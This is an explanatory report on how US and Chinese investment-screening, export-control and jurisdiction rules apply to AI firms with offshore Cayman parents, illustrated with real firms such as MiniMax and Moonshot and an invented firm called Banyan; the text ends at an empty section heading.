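# AI firms that span the United States and China, and how far national safety rules can bind them

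## What does it mean for an AI firm to operate in two rival states?

A cross-border AI firm is an AI company with owners, staff, computing power, data or users in both the United States and China, either directly or through a third country such as Singapore. The two governments see each other as rivals in AI, and each can legally stop money, chips, software and skilled people from helping the other. A firm that operates in both countries deals with officials on both sides who distrust each other. The best-known cases are TikTok and Manus. In 2024, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the video app or lose the American market. The Chinese government reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders and a base in Singapore.

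### The parts of a firm

MiniMax, which develops language and video models, is a useful example because it publishes its accounts. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its registered office is a post-office box in Grand Cayman, its headquarters are in the Xuhui district of Shanghai, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. Customers outside mainland China supplied 73% of its $79 million revenue in 2025. Its backers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to Maples Group (2026), the law firm that advised it on Cayman law. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and other film studios sued it in California.

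Registration is the easiest of these parts to move. Founders register a company by filing papers, and they choose the place for its taxes, company law and familiarity to investors. A headquarters is harder to move because managers have to work there. The ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, may be in a third place. MiroMind, an AI lab owned by the investment firm Shanda Group, gives Singapore as its headquarters, but its statement *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* (January 2026) is datelined both Singapore and Redwood City, California. In it, Shanda Group announced that it had divided functions among its companies with local rules in mind.

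An official cannot tell who controls MiniMax from its share count or Cayman register alone. The founder, Yan Junjie, and associated companies hold about a quarter of the shares, but most of those shares carry extra votes, and a Hong Kong trust company is the trustee for most of them.

Employees can move between countries, and this is easier for a firm with a small staff. MiniMax, for example, had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Employees who move keep their nationality, and some laws apply to citizens even when they are abroad.

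AI developers can rent chips over a network, so their engineers can work far from the chips they use. MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025, more than three times its revenue, and attributes the year's increase in that spending mainly to cloud services for training. One of its main suppliers is the cloud business of Alibaba, which is also a large shareholder in MiniMax. The supply contract allowed for up to $115 million of purchases in 2026.

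A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weight files and enough suitable chips can run the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, describes moving a model between countries as trivial, even though the legality of training or using it may differ between them. For instance, if a developer trained a model on Europeans' personal data, the training probably broke EU data law, but it is unclear what European regulators should do about someone who adapts the finished model for a local purpose. A firm can move data just as easily, collecting a conversation in one country, storing it in a second and training on it in a third. A single firm's users can also be spread across many countries, and MiniMax reports more than 236 million users to date in over 200 countries and regions.

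### The offshore parent

The Cayman Islands come up so often because Chinese startups have a standard way of raising money. The founders register a holding company offshore, and foreign funds buy shares in it, usually with dollars. The holding company owns subsidiaries in China, which employ the engineers and do the work. It may also own subsidiaries elsewhere. For example, two of MiniMax's main subsidiaries are in Singapore and operate its consumer apps. To go public, the offshore parent lists in Hong Kong or New York. Bankers call such a company a "red chip".

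AI firms use contracts instead of ownership where Chinese law limits foreign shareholdings. The offshore group signs agreements with a Chinese company that holds the necessary licences. These agreements give the group control of the company and its profits without the shares. Accountants call the Chinese company a variable interest entity, or VIE. Nasdaq-listed Maase (2026) describes itself in its prospectus as a Cayman holding company "with no business operations of its own", dependent on contracts with a firm in Chongqing. MiniMax used the same arrangement until June 2025, because China caps foreign ownership of many internet services at 50%. It then moved the licensed activities into two companies that Yan controls, which now sell support services to the group.

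A firm with a Cayman parent is still within China's reach. MiniMax's parent relies on its subsidiaries for money to pay dividends, and Chinese law lets the mainland subsidiaries pay out only profits calculated under Chinese accounting rules. Those subsidiaries must also set aside at least a tenth of their after-tax profit each year until the reserve equals half their registered capital. The engineers and licences are also mostly in China. An investor in such a parent holds a claim under Cayman law on assets that Chinese officials can regulate directly.

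Beijing has lately been closing this route. In March 2023 it began requiring Chinese businesses with offshore parents to get approval before listing abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters story of 21 November, cites unnamed people who say the securities regulator has now told law firms that red chips set up after the 2023 rules must redomicile to China before listing outside the mainland. The guidance is confidential, and the regulator had not commented when the story ran. The same story reports that the AI developer StepFun is already moving its legal home back to China. *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026) reports that 01.AI, another Chinese developer, restructured its offshore holdings before a planned Hong Kong listing.

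Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is an example of such a move. It plans to wind up its Cayman company, buy back early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in its main company in mainland China, according to *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 that relies on the *Wall Street Journal*. Investors may still be able to deal in dollars through companies outside the mainland. Accounts differ on how far Moonshot has got: The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* describes the overhaul as done, while the Chinese article, from mid-November, describes it as under way. Older firms may keep the old arrangement. MiniMax, founded in 2021, was still a Cayman company according to its shareholder circular of 26 August 2026, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*.

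### Making a rule, judging a case, enforcing the judgment

Lawyers distinguish three things a state may do to a firm, because different limits apply to each. The state may make law for people, property or conduct; apply that law to a case, usually in a court; and use its power to compel obedience. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes these definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, an influential American summary of the law.

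A state that makes a rule for conduct abroad needs what that summary calls a "genuine connection" to the thing it regulates. Four kinds of connection matter most for AI firms:

- Territory. A state may regulate what people do on its soil. China may make rules for MiniMax's managers in Shanghai, wherever the parent has its registered office.
- Nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. American sanctions on Cuba bind US citizens wherever they live. For companies, the United States looks sometimes at the place of incorporation, sometimes at the main place of business and sometimes at both, so a firm like MiniMax could count as Caymanian under one statute and Chinese under another.
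- Effects at home. A state may regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm inside its borders. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to reinsurers in Britain whose alleged agreement hurt insurers in the United States, although British regulators already supervised them.
- Access to the home market. A state may set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. One Californian AI law, SB 942, covers systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is based, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains.

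The last of these is missing from the traditional list in the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), though newer work such as *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) includes it. It is perhaps best understood as an indirect form of territorial jurisdiction, because the sale happens at home and the state makes the seller's behaviour elsewhere a condition of the sale. The traditional list includes a further ground for acts abroad directed against a state's security, but its usual examples, such as espionage and counterfeiting, are narrow.

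These grounds overlap, so Washington and Beijing can both have a valid claim to regulate the same firm, and international law currently has no settled way to choose between them. Under an earlier American summary, from 1987, a state had to refrain from regulating when doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The Supreme Court later dismissed this kind of case-by-case weighing as "too complex to prove workable", and the 2018 summary reduced reasonableness to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states practise such balancing to make it customary law, but argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention, still require some restraint.

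American courts read a federal statute as applying only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. For a federal safety law to cover developers in Shanghai, Congress would have to make clear that it applies abroad.

A court needs its own link to a defendant before it can judge a case. Under the US Constitution, a defendant from elsewhere must have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let plaintiffs sue a multinational over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas, because the multinational was not "essentially at home" in the place where they sued. The studios' case against MiniMax concerns Hailuo AI, a video generator that they say reproduces their characters. MiniMax denies infringement and considers the claims meritless.

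### When the staff, assets and records are elsewhere

Even if the studios win, and the law and the court's power to hear the case are clear, the United States is not allowed to seize property abroad to satisfy the judgment. The American Society of International Law calls enforcement "primarily territorial". The studios would have to find MiniMax assets inside the United States, such as money that American customers owe it, or persuade a court in a country where it has assets to help.

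A government can fine an AI firm more easily than it can inspect the firm's work abroad. An American statute might require every developer with a million American users to report serious incidents, keep records of its safety tests and admit inspectors. Congress could probably justify the statute by the firm's effects in the United States or its access to the American market, and a court could probably hear a case against a firm with that many local customers. But if the firm's engineers and test records were in Shanghai, American inspectors could not lawfully investigate there without China's consent, just as Chinese inspectors would need American consent to investigate in the United States. The United States could fine the firm, up to whatever it could collect, or shut it out of the American market, but neither step would produce the test records. And if the firm had already published the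 model's weights, Americans who had downloaded them could go on running the model.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, also concludes that a national regulator has direct authority only over firms and users in its territory, so it can bind a foreign provider only if that provider sells or operates there. The study rates national regulators as strong on enforcement but gives multilateral bodies the advantage in verification, which means checking whether a firm has done what it reports. This gap has long existed on the internet. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who have little leverage to make websites hosted in the United States take down their fellow citizens' content.

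Even a firm that wants access to a market may change less than the regulator hoped. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) relays an argument by Christoph that AI compliance is divisible, meaning a firm can sell the same model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that go with it. That seems right for rules about paperwork, but if a rule required a change to the model itself, a firm that prefers to maintain one model might ship the change to every country.

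### Safety rules and security controls

The laws that apply to these firms have two different purposes, one of which is to make AI safe. A safety rule is a legal duty meant to prevent harm from an AI system, whoever owns it. Rules for the most capable models mostly address mass disinformation, loss of human control over AI, and help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and so far they have relied largely on reporting and transparency, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Much risk management is still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law.

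A security control is a legal limit meant to keep money, technology, data or people from strengthening a rival state. The order for young red chips to return to China resembles one, since it tightens Beijing's control over capital and ownership regardless of whether any company's model is dangerous. A clearer example is the set of export controls China proposed in October 2026, which would cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the controls would restrict the transfer of a model's underlying technology abroad but not foreigners' use of the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software).

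Suppose a developer in Shanghai has a new model, and those export controls are in force alongside a law requiring developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. The developer would comply with the safety law but break the export controls if it ran the tests, fixed the problems it found, and then sent the weights to a customer's servers in Frankfurt without permission. If it skipped the tests, kept the weights in Shanghai and sold access worldwide through an API, it would break the safety law, but on the CCTV account's reading the export controls would not apply.

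The two purposes are sometimes hard to separate. A limit on who may obtain a model that is good at cyberattacks could serve both, and officials have reasons to describe one as the other.

So far, governments have mostly used their power over cross-border AI firms for security, by blocking sales, ordering divestments and withholding approvals. A state can do this largely by refusing something it controls, such as a licence, a listing or access to its market. Safety rules usually require the firm to provide something, such as test results, access for inspectors or a truthful account of an accident. It is far from obvious that powers built for security can make firms do this.

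## How do Washington and Beijing decide whose firm it is?

Neither government has a single definition of a Chinese or an American company. Their rules use different tests, based on where the firm is registered, where its managers run it, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, who owns at least half of it, who directs it, and where its technology and founders are from.

An invented firm, Banyan, illustrates the differences. It develops language models large enough for all of the rules below to matter. Its parent is a Cayman company, and its managers work at its headquarters in Singapore. The founders hold Chinese passports and own 45% of the shares. American venture funds own 35%, and a Chinese technology company owns the other 20%. That company is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American items.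 Every share carries one vote. Sixty per cent of the engineers work for a subsidiary in Beijing, where they built the first models. The founders live in Singapore and fly to Beijing most months.

### Registration, management and headquarters

The simplest test is where a company is registered. Since January 2025, the US outbound investment rule has banned some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and required notice of others. It applies to companies incorporated in China, as does the COINS Act, the December 2025 law that gives the rule a statutory basis. An investor can check a register in minutes, but the test doesn't cover parent companies registered in the Cayman Islands, including those of Banyan and MiniMax. It does cover Banyan's subsidiary in Beijing.

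Both laws also cover a company with its principal place of business in China. The current rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal trade regulations, defines this as the main place from which managers direct the company. MiniMax, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, counts as Chinese under this test, but Banyan does not. A firm can escape the test by moving a few executives, even if the rest of its staff stay where they are.

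The US Treasury wants to close that gap. In October 2026 it published draft rules under the COINS Act in which a firm's principal place of business would include the place of its main activities, wherever its formal headquarters are, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). Rhodium, a research firm, thinks the change is probably meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case, in which the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark, an American venture fund, after Manus had moved to Singapore. Banyan would probably count as Chinese under the draft, since most of its engineers are in Beijing. Its lawyers could reply that an AI firm's main activity is training models on rented chips, or selling access to those models, and that Banyan does neither in China.

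A test based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters is meant for a different tactic, in which a Chinese group buys through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added this test to its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2023. Under it, a data-centre company in Malaysia can need a licence for such chips if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The test works well against the foreign arms of large Chinese groups. It does not cover Banyan, whose top company is the Cayman parent, run from Singapore. No shareholder holds more than half of Banyan's votes, so none is a parent in the usual sense.

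### Half the shares

The current outbound rule also has an ownership test, and Banyan counts as Chinese today because of it. A company is Chinese if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the voting power of its board. Any one of the three is enough, so a Chinese founder with a quarter of the equity and most of the votes could alone make a firm Chinese. Chinese persons include companies, state bodies and individual citizens or permanent residents of China, except individuals who are also American citizens or permanent residents. Banyan's founders hold 45% and its Chinese investor holds 20%, a total of 65%.

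The test also follows chains of ownership, up to a point. Suppose a Shanghai company owns half of a Singapore holding company, which owns half of an AI lab. The holding company counts as Chinese because the Shanghai company owns half of it, and the lab counts as Chinese because the holding company owns half of it, even though the Shanghai company's economic share of the lab is only 25%.

BIS used the same 50% line for a narrower purpose in its Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025. The Entity List names organisations, but a listed company may own many others that are not on it. The Affiliates Rule would extend the limits on listed companies to any company at least half owned by them. BIS would not have to find and list each new subsidiary, but exporters would have to trace their customers' owners. The rule would not cover Banyan, because a listed company owns only 20% of it and its founders'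 Chinese citizenship is irrelevant to the test.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES linked the decision to diplomacy in its headline, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). During the suspension, the Entity List limits do not apply to a listed company's subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS has named the subsidiary itself or it passes the goods to its parent. The subsidiary may still need a licence under other controls, including those on advanced chips.

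Any ownership test with a 50% threshold gives owners a reason to stop at 49%. An investor who holds 49% and can veto the budget may have more say in a firm than one who holds 51% but doesn't want to run it.

### What the COINS Act changes

The COINS Act restricts American investment in a "covered foreign person". In the statutory text, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* reproduces, a foreign company can meet this definition in three ways:

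- it is incorporated in China, organised under Chinese law or has a principal place of business there;
- it is "subject to the direction or control" of the Chinese state, a company of the kind just described, or a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee or the country's political leadership;
- those same parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly.

The Act also covers members of the Central Committee and political leadership as individuals. It extends to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, but this matters little for the firms discussed here.

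The Act lacks the current rule's financial test. Under that test, a company with no Chinese owners can be covered if it has a stake or board seat in Chinese AI developers, or contractual power over them, and if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs comes through them. This can cover an offshore parent that controls its Chinese business by contract and owns no shares in it.

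The financial test has a weakness for AI firms, however, because its result can depend on which office rents the computing. Suppose Banyan has annual operating costs of $100 million, of which $30 million goes on the Beijing subsidiary and $70 million on cloud computing that the Singapore office rents. The subsidiary then accounts for 30% of operating costs, although it employs 60% of the engineers. If the subsidiary signed the cloud contract instead, it would account for 100%, even though the engineers would be doing the same work on the same chips.

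The current rule already has an ownership test alongside this financial test, so the law firm Pillsbury is only partly right to describe the Act as replacing the financial test with an ownership test. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out that Congress narrowed the individuals whose shares count from all Chinese citizens and permanent residents to political leaders and members of the Central Committee. The 45% held by Banyan's founders would no longer count, which would leave the Chinese investor's 20%. On the ownership test alone, the Act is more lenient than the current rule.

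The Act may make up for this with its test of direction or control. The current rule has a similar test, but only for companies that the Chinese government can direct. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) said the addition would likely be one of the Act's most meaningful practical changes. Congress left the Treasury to define these terms, as Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) noted, so their meaning depended on the draft.

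The Treasury's draft defines control broadly. As Rhodium Group describes it, any individual with Chinese citizenship or permanent residence can be the person in control, not just an official or a company. The power to direct management may come from votes, from a contract "or otherwise". Congress had stopped counting ordinary Chinese citizens as owners, but under the draft they could still make a firm Chinese by controlling it. Banyan would therefore count as Chinese again, because its founders run the company and hold its largest block of shares.

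The limits of this are unclear. If three founders held 15% each, the Treasury would have to decide whether to treat them as one group. If "or otherwise" includes the authority of a chief executive, a Dutch startup with Dutch owners could count as Chinese because it hired a Chinese citizen to run it. An investor might also argue in court that the Treasury had gone beyond the Act, which does not mention ordinary citizens. The Treasury would probably answer that Congress made the whole definition subject to regulations.

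None of this is in force. The Treasury Department's draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is open for comment until 7 December 2026, and the final version is due by 13 March 2027. The existing rule applies until then, and the draft would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The final text could be narrower, but early forecasts have not held up well. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues expected that the Act would mostly codify existing practice. The definition also matters more than it used to, because the draft would ban American investment in covered developers of any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict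 US Investments* (2026) explains.

Control is an older test in the screening of investment coming into the United States. CFIUS, the committee that does this screening, treats a company as foreign if foreign nationals control it, even if it is incorporated in the United States, according to the law firm Troutman. Registering in Delaware would therefore not make Banyan American for CFIUS purposes. It would, however, make Banyan a "United States person" under the COINS Act, which would subject Banyan itself to the limits on investing in China.

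### How Beijing looks past the corporate form

Chinese officials, by contrast, mainly ask whether someone in China is sending money, technology or control abroad, and a firm's registration in the Cayman Islands does little to settle that. Beijing reversed Manus's sale to Meta, for instance, even though Manus was based in Singapore.

China's Regulation on Outbound Investment, in force since 1 July 2026, puts much of this approach into law. It applies to investors within China, including individual residents as well as companies. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) reads "within China" broadly. Founders of a startup with substantial assets or operations in China will usually have to spend time there to manage it, and the law firm thinks their presence may be enough for jurisdiction even if they are not Chinese citizens and do not stay long. This is a law firm's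 warning to clients, and the agencies, which have yet to publish detailed rules, may settle on something narrower.

The origin of the technology also matters. Investors may not use an outbound investment to move technology whose export China bans, or to move restricted technology without a licence. The regulation expressly covers indirect methods that some investors had treated as a grey area before July: relocating technical staff, giving technical guidance across the border and arranging training abroad. How much the rule covers depends on which technologies China restricts, and the controls it proposed in October 2026 would add large language models.

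Banyan is within the regulation's reach on both counts. Its first models come from Beijing, most of its engineers are still there, and its founders visit often. If the founders had emigrated years ago and built everything in Singapore, the regulation would give Beijing little basis to act, regardless of their citizenship.

The current American ownership test is almost the reverse. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for twenty years counts as a Chinese owner, while a Singaporean who runs a laboratory in Beijing does not, unless they have Chinese permanent residence. For goods and technology, however, Washington also looks beyond a company's legal form. American export law still applies when a foreign company re-exports items under US jurisdiction or transfers them within another country, so a chip's origin can matter long after it is sold.

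### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows Banyan's position under each law and how it changes when one fact changes. The four American columns show whether Banyan counts as Chinese or, for the Affiliates Rule, whether it is under the same restrictions as a listed company. The COINS Act column uses the wording of the statute without the Treasury's draft definitions.

| Fact changed | Current outbound rule | COINS Act wording | Treasury draft | Affiliates Rule, if revived | China's outbound regulation |
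|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes: 65% Chinese-held | Probably not: 20% counts | Yes: founders direct it | No: 20% listed | Applies |
| Founders become Singaporean citizens | Only if it meets the financial test | Probably not | Probably: engineers in Beijing | No | Probably still applies |
| Founders sell 20% of the company to US funds | Only if it meets the financial test | Probably not | Probably | No | Applies |
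| Listed investor buys 30% from US funds | Yes | Yes: it now owns half | Yes | Yes | Applies |
| Managers move to Beijing | Yes | Yes: principal place of business | Yes | No | Applies |
| All engineers move to Singapore | Yes | Probably not | Yes: founders direct it | No | Applies, and the move may need a licence |

If the founders became Singaporean, the Chinese share under the current American rule would fall from 65% to 20%, even though they would still run the laboratory in Beijing. Getting American green cards would have the same effect, even if they kept their Chinese passports. The Chinese government's position would hardly change, because it depends on where the founders and engineers work.

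Moving the engineers has nearly the opposite effect. It would do more than any other change in the table to take Banyan's daily work out of Chinese officials' reach, but Banyan would still count as Chinese under the current American rule because of its owners, and under the draft because of its founders. A founder who moved the engineers out of China to satisfy Washington could therefore fail to do so, and could also break Chinese law if the engineers took restricted technology with them.

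If Banyan sells shares to American funds, both governments can end up with a reason to treat it as their own. If a single American fund ended up with 55% of the votes, the current outbound rule would treat Banyan as a foreign company controlled by that fund, and the American limits would apply to Banyan's own investments in Chinese AI firms. China's regulation would still apply to the people and technology in Beijing.

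More than one fact about Banyan would have to change for it to belong to neither country. If the founders were Singaporean, the engineers had always worked in Singapore, the Chinese investor kept its 20% without special rights, and no single American fund had a majority, none of the tests above would make Banyan Chinese or American. Singapore could regulate it, and so could any country where it sold its models, but neither Washington nor Beijing could treat it as a national company. If the founders were instead Chinese citizens who had emigrated long before, Banyan would count as Chinese under the current American rule, but China's regulation would barely apply to it.

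A positive answer also has different consequences in the two capitals. When Banyan is Chinese under the outbound rule, the duties fall mainly on Americans who want to invest in it. They are liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what kind of firm it was, so in practice an investor's lawyers usually decide the question before any official does. The help available to investors under the COINS Act includes non-binding advice from the Treasury and possibly a public list of covered firms. Pillsbury reads the list as compulsory, while Egan and colleagues read it as optional and warn that it would be incomplete. The classification does not give American officials the right to enter Banyan's offices or see its safety tests. When China's regulation applies, Chinese officials can give orders to the founders while they are in China, and to the subsidiary that employs most of the engineers.

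## How has investment screening treated these firms?

The United States and China each screen both inbound and outbound investment. The United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies and restricts American investment in Chinese ones. China reviews foreign purchases of Chinese businesses and used this power to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus. Since July 2026 it has also had a broader law on Chinese investment abroad. All of these rules could apply to Banyan, because it has American and Chinese shareholders, most of its engineers are in Beijing, and it might one day want to buy an American start-up.

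### Foreign money in American companies

CFIUS mainly reviews mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law strengthened its powers over investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Filing is usually voluntary but compulsory in some cases, such as when a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in one of those companies. The Treasury and a second agency then have 45 days to assess the risk (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The committee can clear a deal, with or without conditions, and the president can suspend or ban it. If a buyer never files, the committee can still open a review years later and the president can order a sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

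Chinese investments accounted for the most formal notices to CFIUS in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Bans are rare, and Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) counts four presidential decisions across 2024 and 2025. CFIUS has no role when an American fund buys shares in Banyan, because no American business is being sold. The outbound investment rule covers that purchase.

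### American money in Chinese AI

Officials do not review deals one by one under the outbound rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, requires a notice, or neither. The Treasury Department chose numerical tests partly for this reason. In its 2024 final rule, it described control in CFIUS cases as a "heavily fact dependent determination", which would be hard for investors to make on their own.

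The rule binds "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese investor without a green card therefore counts as a US person while attending meetings in San Francisco. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making banned investments. An American partner in a Singaporean fund may not direct the fund into a banned deal. To be safe, the partner has to stay out of the decision, the deal documents and the negotiations.

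The Treasury's rules cover share purchases, convertible investments, joint ventures and new operations in China. They also cover loans that carry a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors, and stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI. Publicly traded shares are mostly exempt, as are passive stakes of up to $2 million in an investment fund. The Treasury was aiming at investments that bring prestige, management advice, hiring contacts and easier access to further finance as well as money. A pension fund that buys a few MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange supplies little beyond money. Still, the exemption lets American savers support the share price of a company that an American venture fund might not have been allowed to back. The Congressional Research Service lists such passive investment among the issues Congress may want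 to examine.

What the Chinese firm develops then decides the outcome. The table sets out the tiers for AI, with the draft of October 2026 alongside.

| AI system under development | Rule in force | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Designed only, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Training used more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
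| Training used more than 10²³ operations, but no ban applies | Notice | Ban |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice | Ban |
| Design allows military or surveillance use among other uses | Notice | Ban |
| Any other AI system | Neither | Ban |

A deal that would otherwise need only a notice is banned if the Chinese firm itself is on the Entity List or one of several military and sanctions lists. Banyan is not on any of these lists, but one of its shareholders is.

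Suppose Banyan trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses 30 billion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 27 times the training threshold for a notice but about a quarter of the threshold for a ban, so an American fund could buy a third of Banyan and tell the Treasury afterwards. If Banyan had spent the same computing power mainly on DNA and protein sequences, the purchase would be illegal.

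The example also shows a weakness in the thresholds. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which keeps the operation count down, so a developer can build a strong model and still stay below 10²⁵ operations.

A firm can also count as a developer if it substantially modifies someone else's model, so a start-up that reworks an open-weight model and sells the result may be covered. A firm that fine-tunes such a model only for internal, non-commercial use is usually not covered, unless the use is military, intelligence-related or on a short list of other sensitive uses.

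Investors have 30 days after completing a deal to file a notice. It describes the business reasons for the deal, its value, the investor's shares and board seats, and the Chinese firm's products and known users. Treasury officials may ask questions, but under the rule investors may receive only an electronic acknowledgement. An investor who learns after closing that the rule covered a deal has 30 days from then to report it. The Treasury can cancel a banned deal or force the investor to sell.

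### The draft ban on all AI

In 2024 the Treasury decided against covering the whole AI sector because it expected much greater costs to the American economy and wanted to leave alone AI meant only for commercial or civilian use. Its draft of 22 October 2026 takes the approach it had rejected and would ban American investment in covered firms that develop any "super intelligence system", the term that replaces "AI system" following the president's September order. Stan (2026) writes in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, based on the Treasury's fact sheet, that investors would lose the option of simply reporting such deals.

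Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. That is a fair criticism of the thresholds, but it doesn't by itself justify banning all AI deals. The Treasury could have lowered the thresholds, or required notice of every deal and banned only some. Rhodium reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. On that reading, an American fund could no longer back a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, even if the robots ran on a small model that someone else had trained.

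Opponents may also have a legal argument. The COINS Act lets the Treasury secretary set technical parameters for banned and notifiable technologies in five sectors, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Opponents could say that a ban on every AI system has no technical parameters. The Treasury might reply that Congress let it choose any threshold, including zero.

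The draft adds biotechnology, which the Act does not name but allows the secretary to add after consulting Congress. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notices of biotechnology investments and learn from them. Instead, the draft would ban investment in firms that use biological systems to make drugs or biofuels, and in makers of brain–computer interfaces, sequencing technology, bioinformatics tools and laboratory automation. The ban could therefore cover a Chinese lab that uses AI to design drugs both for its AI and for its biotechnology. The draft also applies to the other countries the Act names, although Stan reports from the fact sheet that Venezuela does not currently meet the definition.

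The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. It would be much stricter for American executives at foreign companies, who already have to stay out of deals that would be banned for an American company. If all covered AI deals were banned, an American on the investment committee of a Paris fund would have to step aside whenever the fund considered investing in a Chinese AI developer. The draft would also make such executives report any notifiable deals they direct, for instance in chips.

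The Treasury may narrow the ban before finishing the rule. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the draft was "just the first step in a fairly long process".

### China's rules on money going abroad

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the Regulation on Outbound Investment as Order 837. The order limits moving technology and covers founders who work in China, and both provisions apply to many AI start-ups, as Banyan's case showed. Article 15 adds a national-security review. The order also covers later transfers and exits, and officials can penalise investors who break it.

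The Chinese order covers exits, a major difference from the American rule, which restricts Americans from buying into Chinese AI firms but not from selling out. Suppose a Shanghai fund buys a fifth of a Singaporean AI lab in August 2026 and agrees two years later to sell its stake to an American technology company. Chinese officials could still have a say over the sale, because the seller is Chinese and the order still applies after the investment is made, even though the money left China long ago and the lab may never have had an office there. The American buyer would have to consider a possible Chinese objection before agreeing a price. It is hard to predict how often this will happen until the detailed rules appear.

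Beijing is pressing start-ups to give up their Cayman parents, which makes it harder for them to take dollars and can also conflict with the American rule. Moonshot, for example, wants to buy out its early Cayman investors and have them reinvest on the mainland. For an American fund, the reinvestment would probably count as a new purchase of shares in a Chinese AI developer. Under the rule in force, the fund might only have to file a notice, depending on how much computing power Moonshot has used to train its models. Under the draft, the fund could not reinvest unless an exception applied. It would otherwise have to take the cash and leave, even if both it and Moonshot wanted it to stay.

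### What happened to American investment

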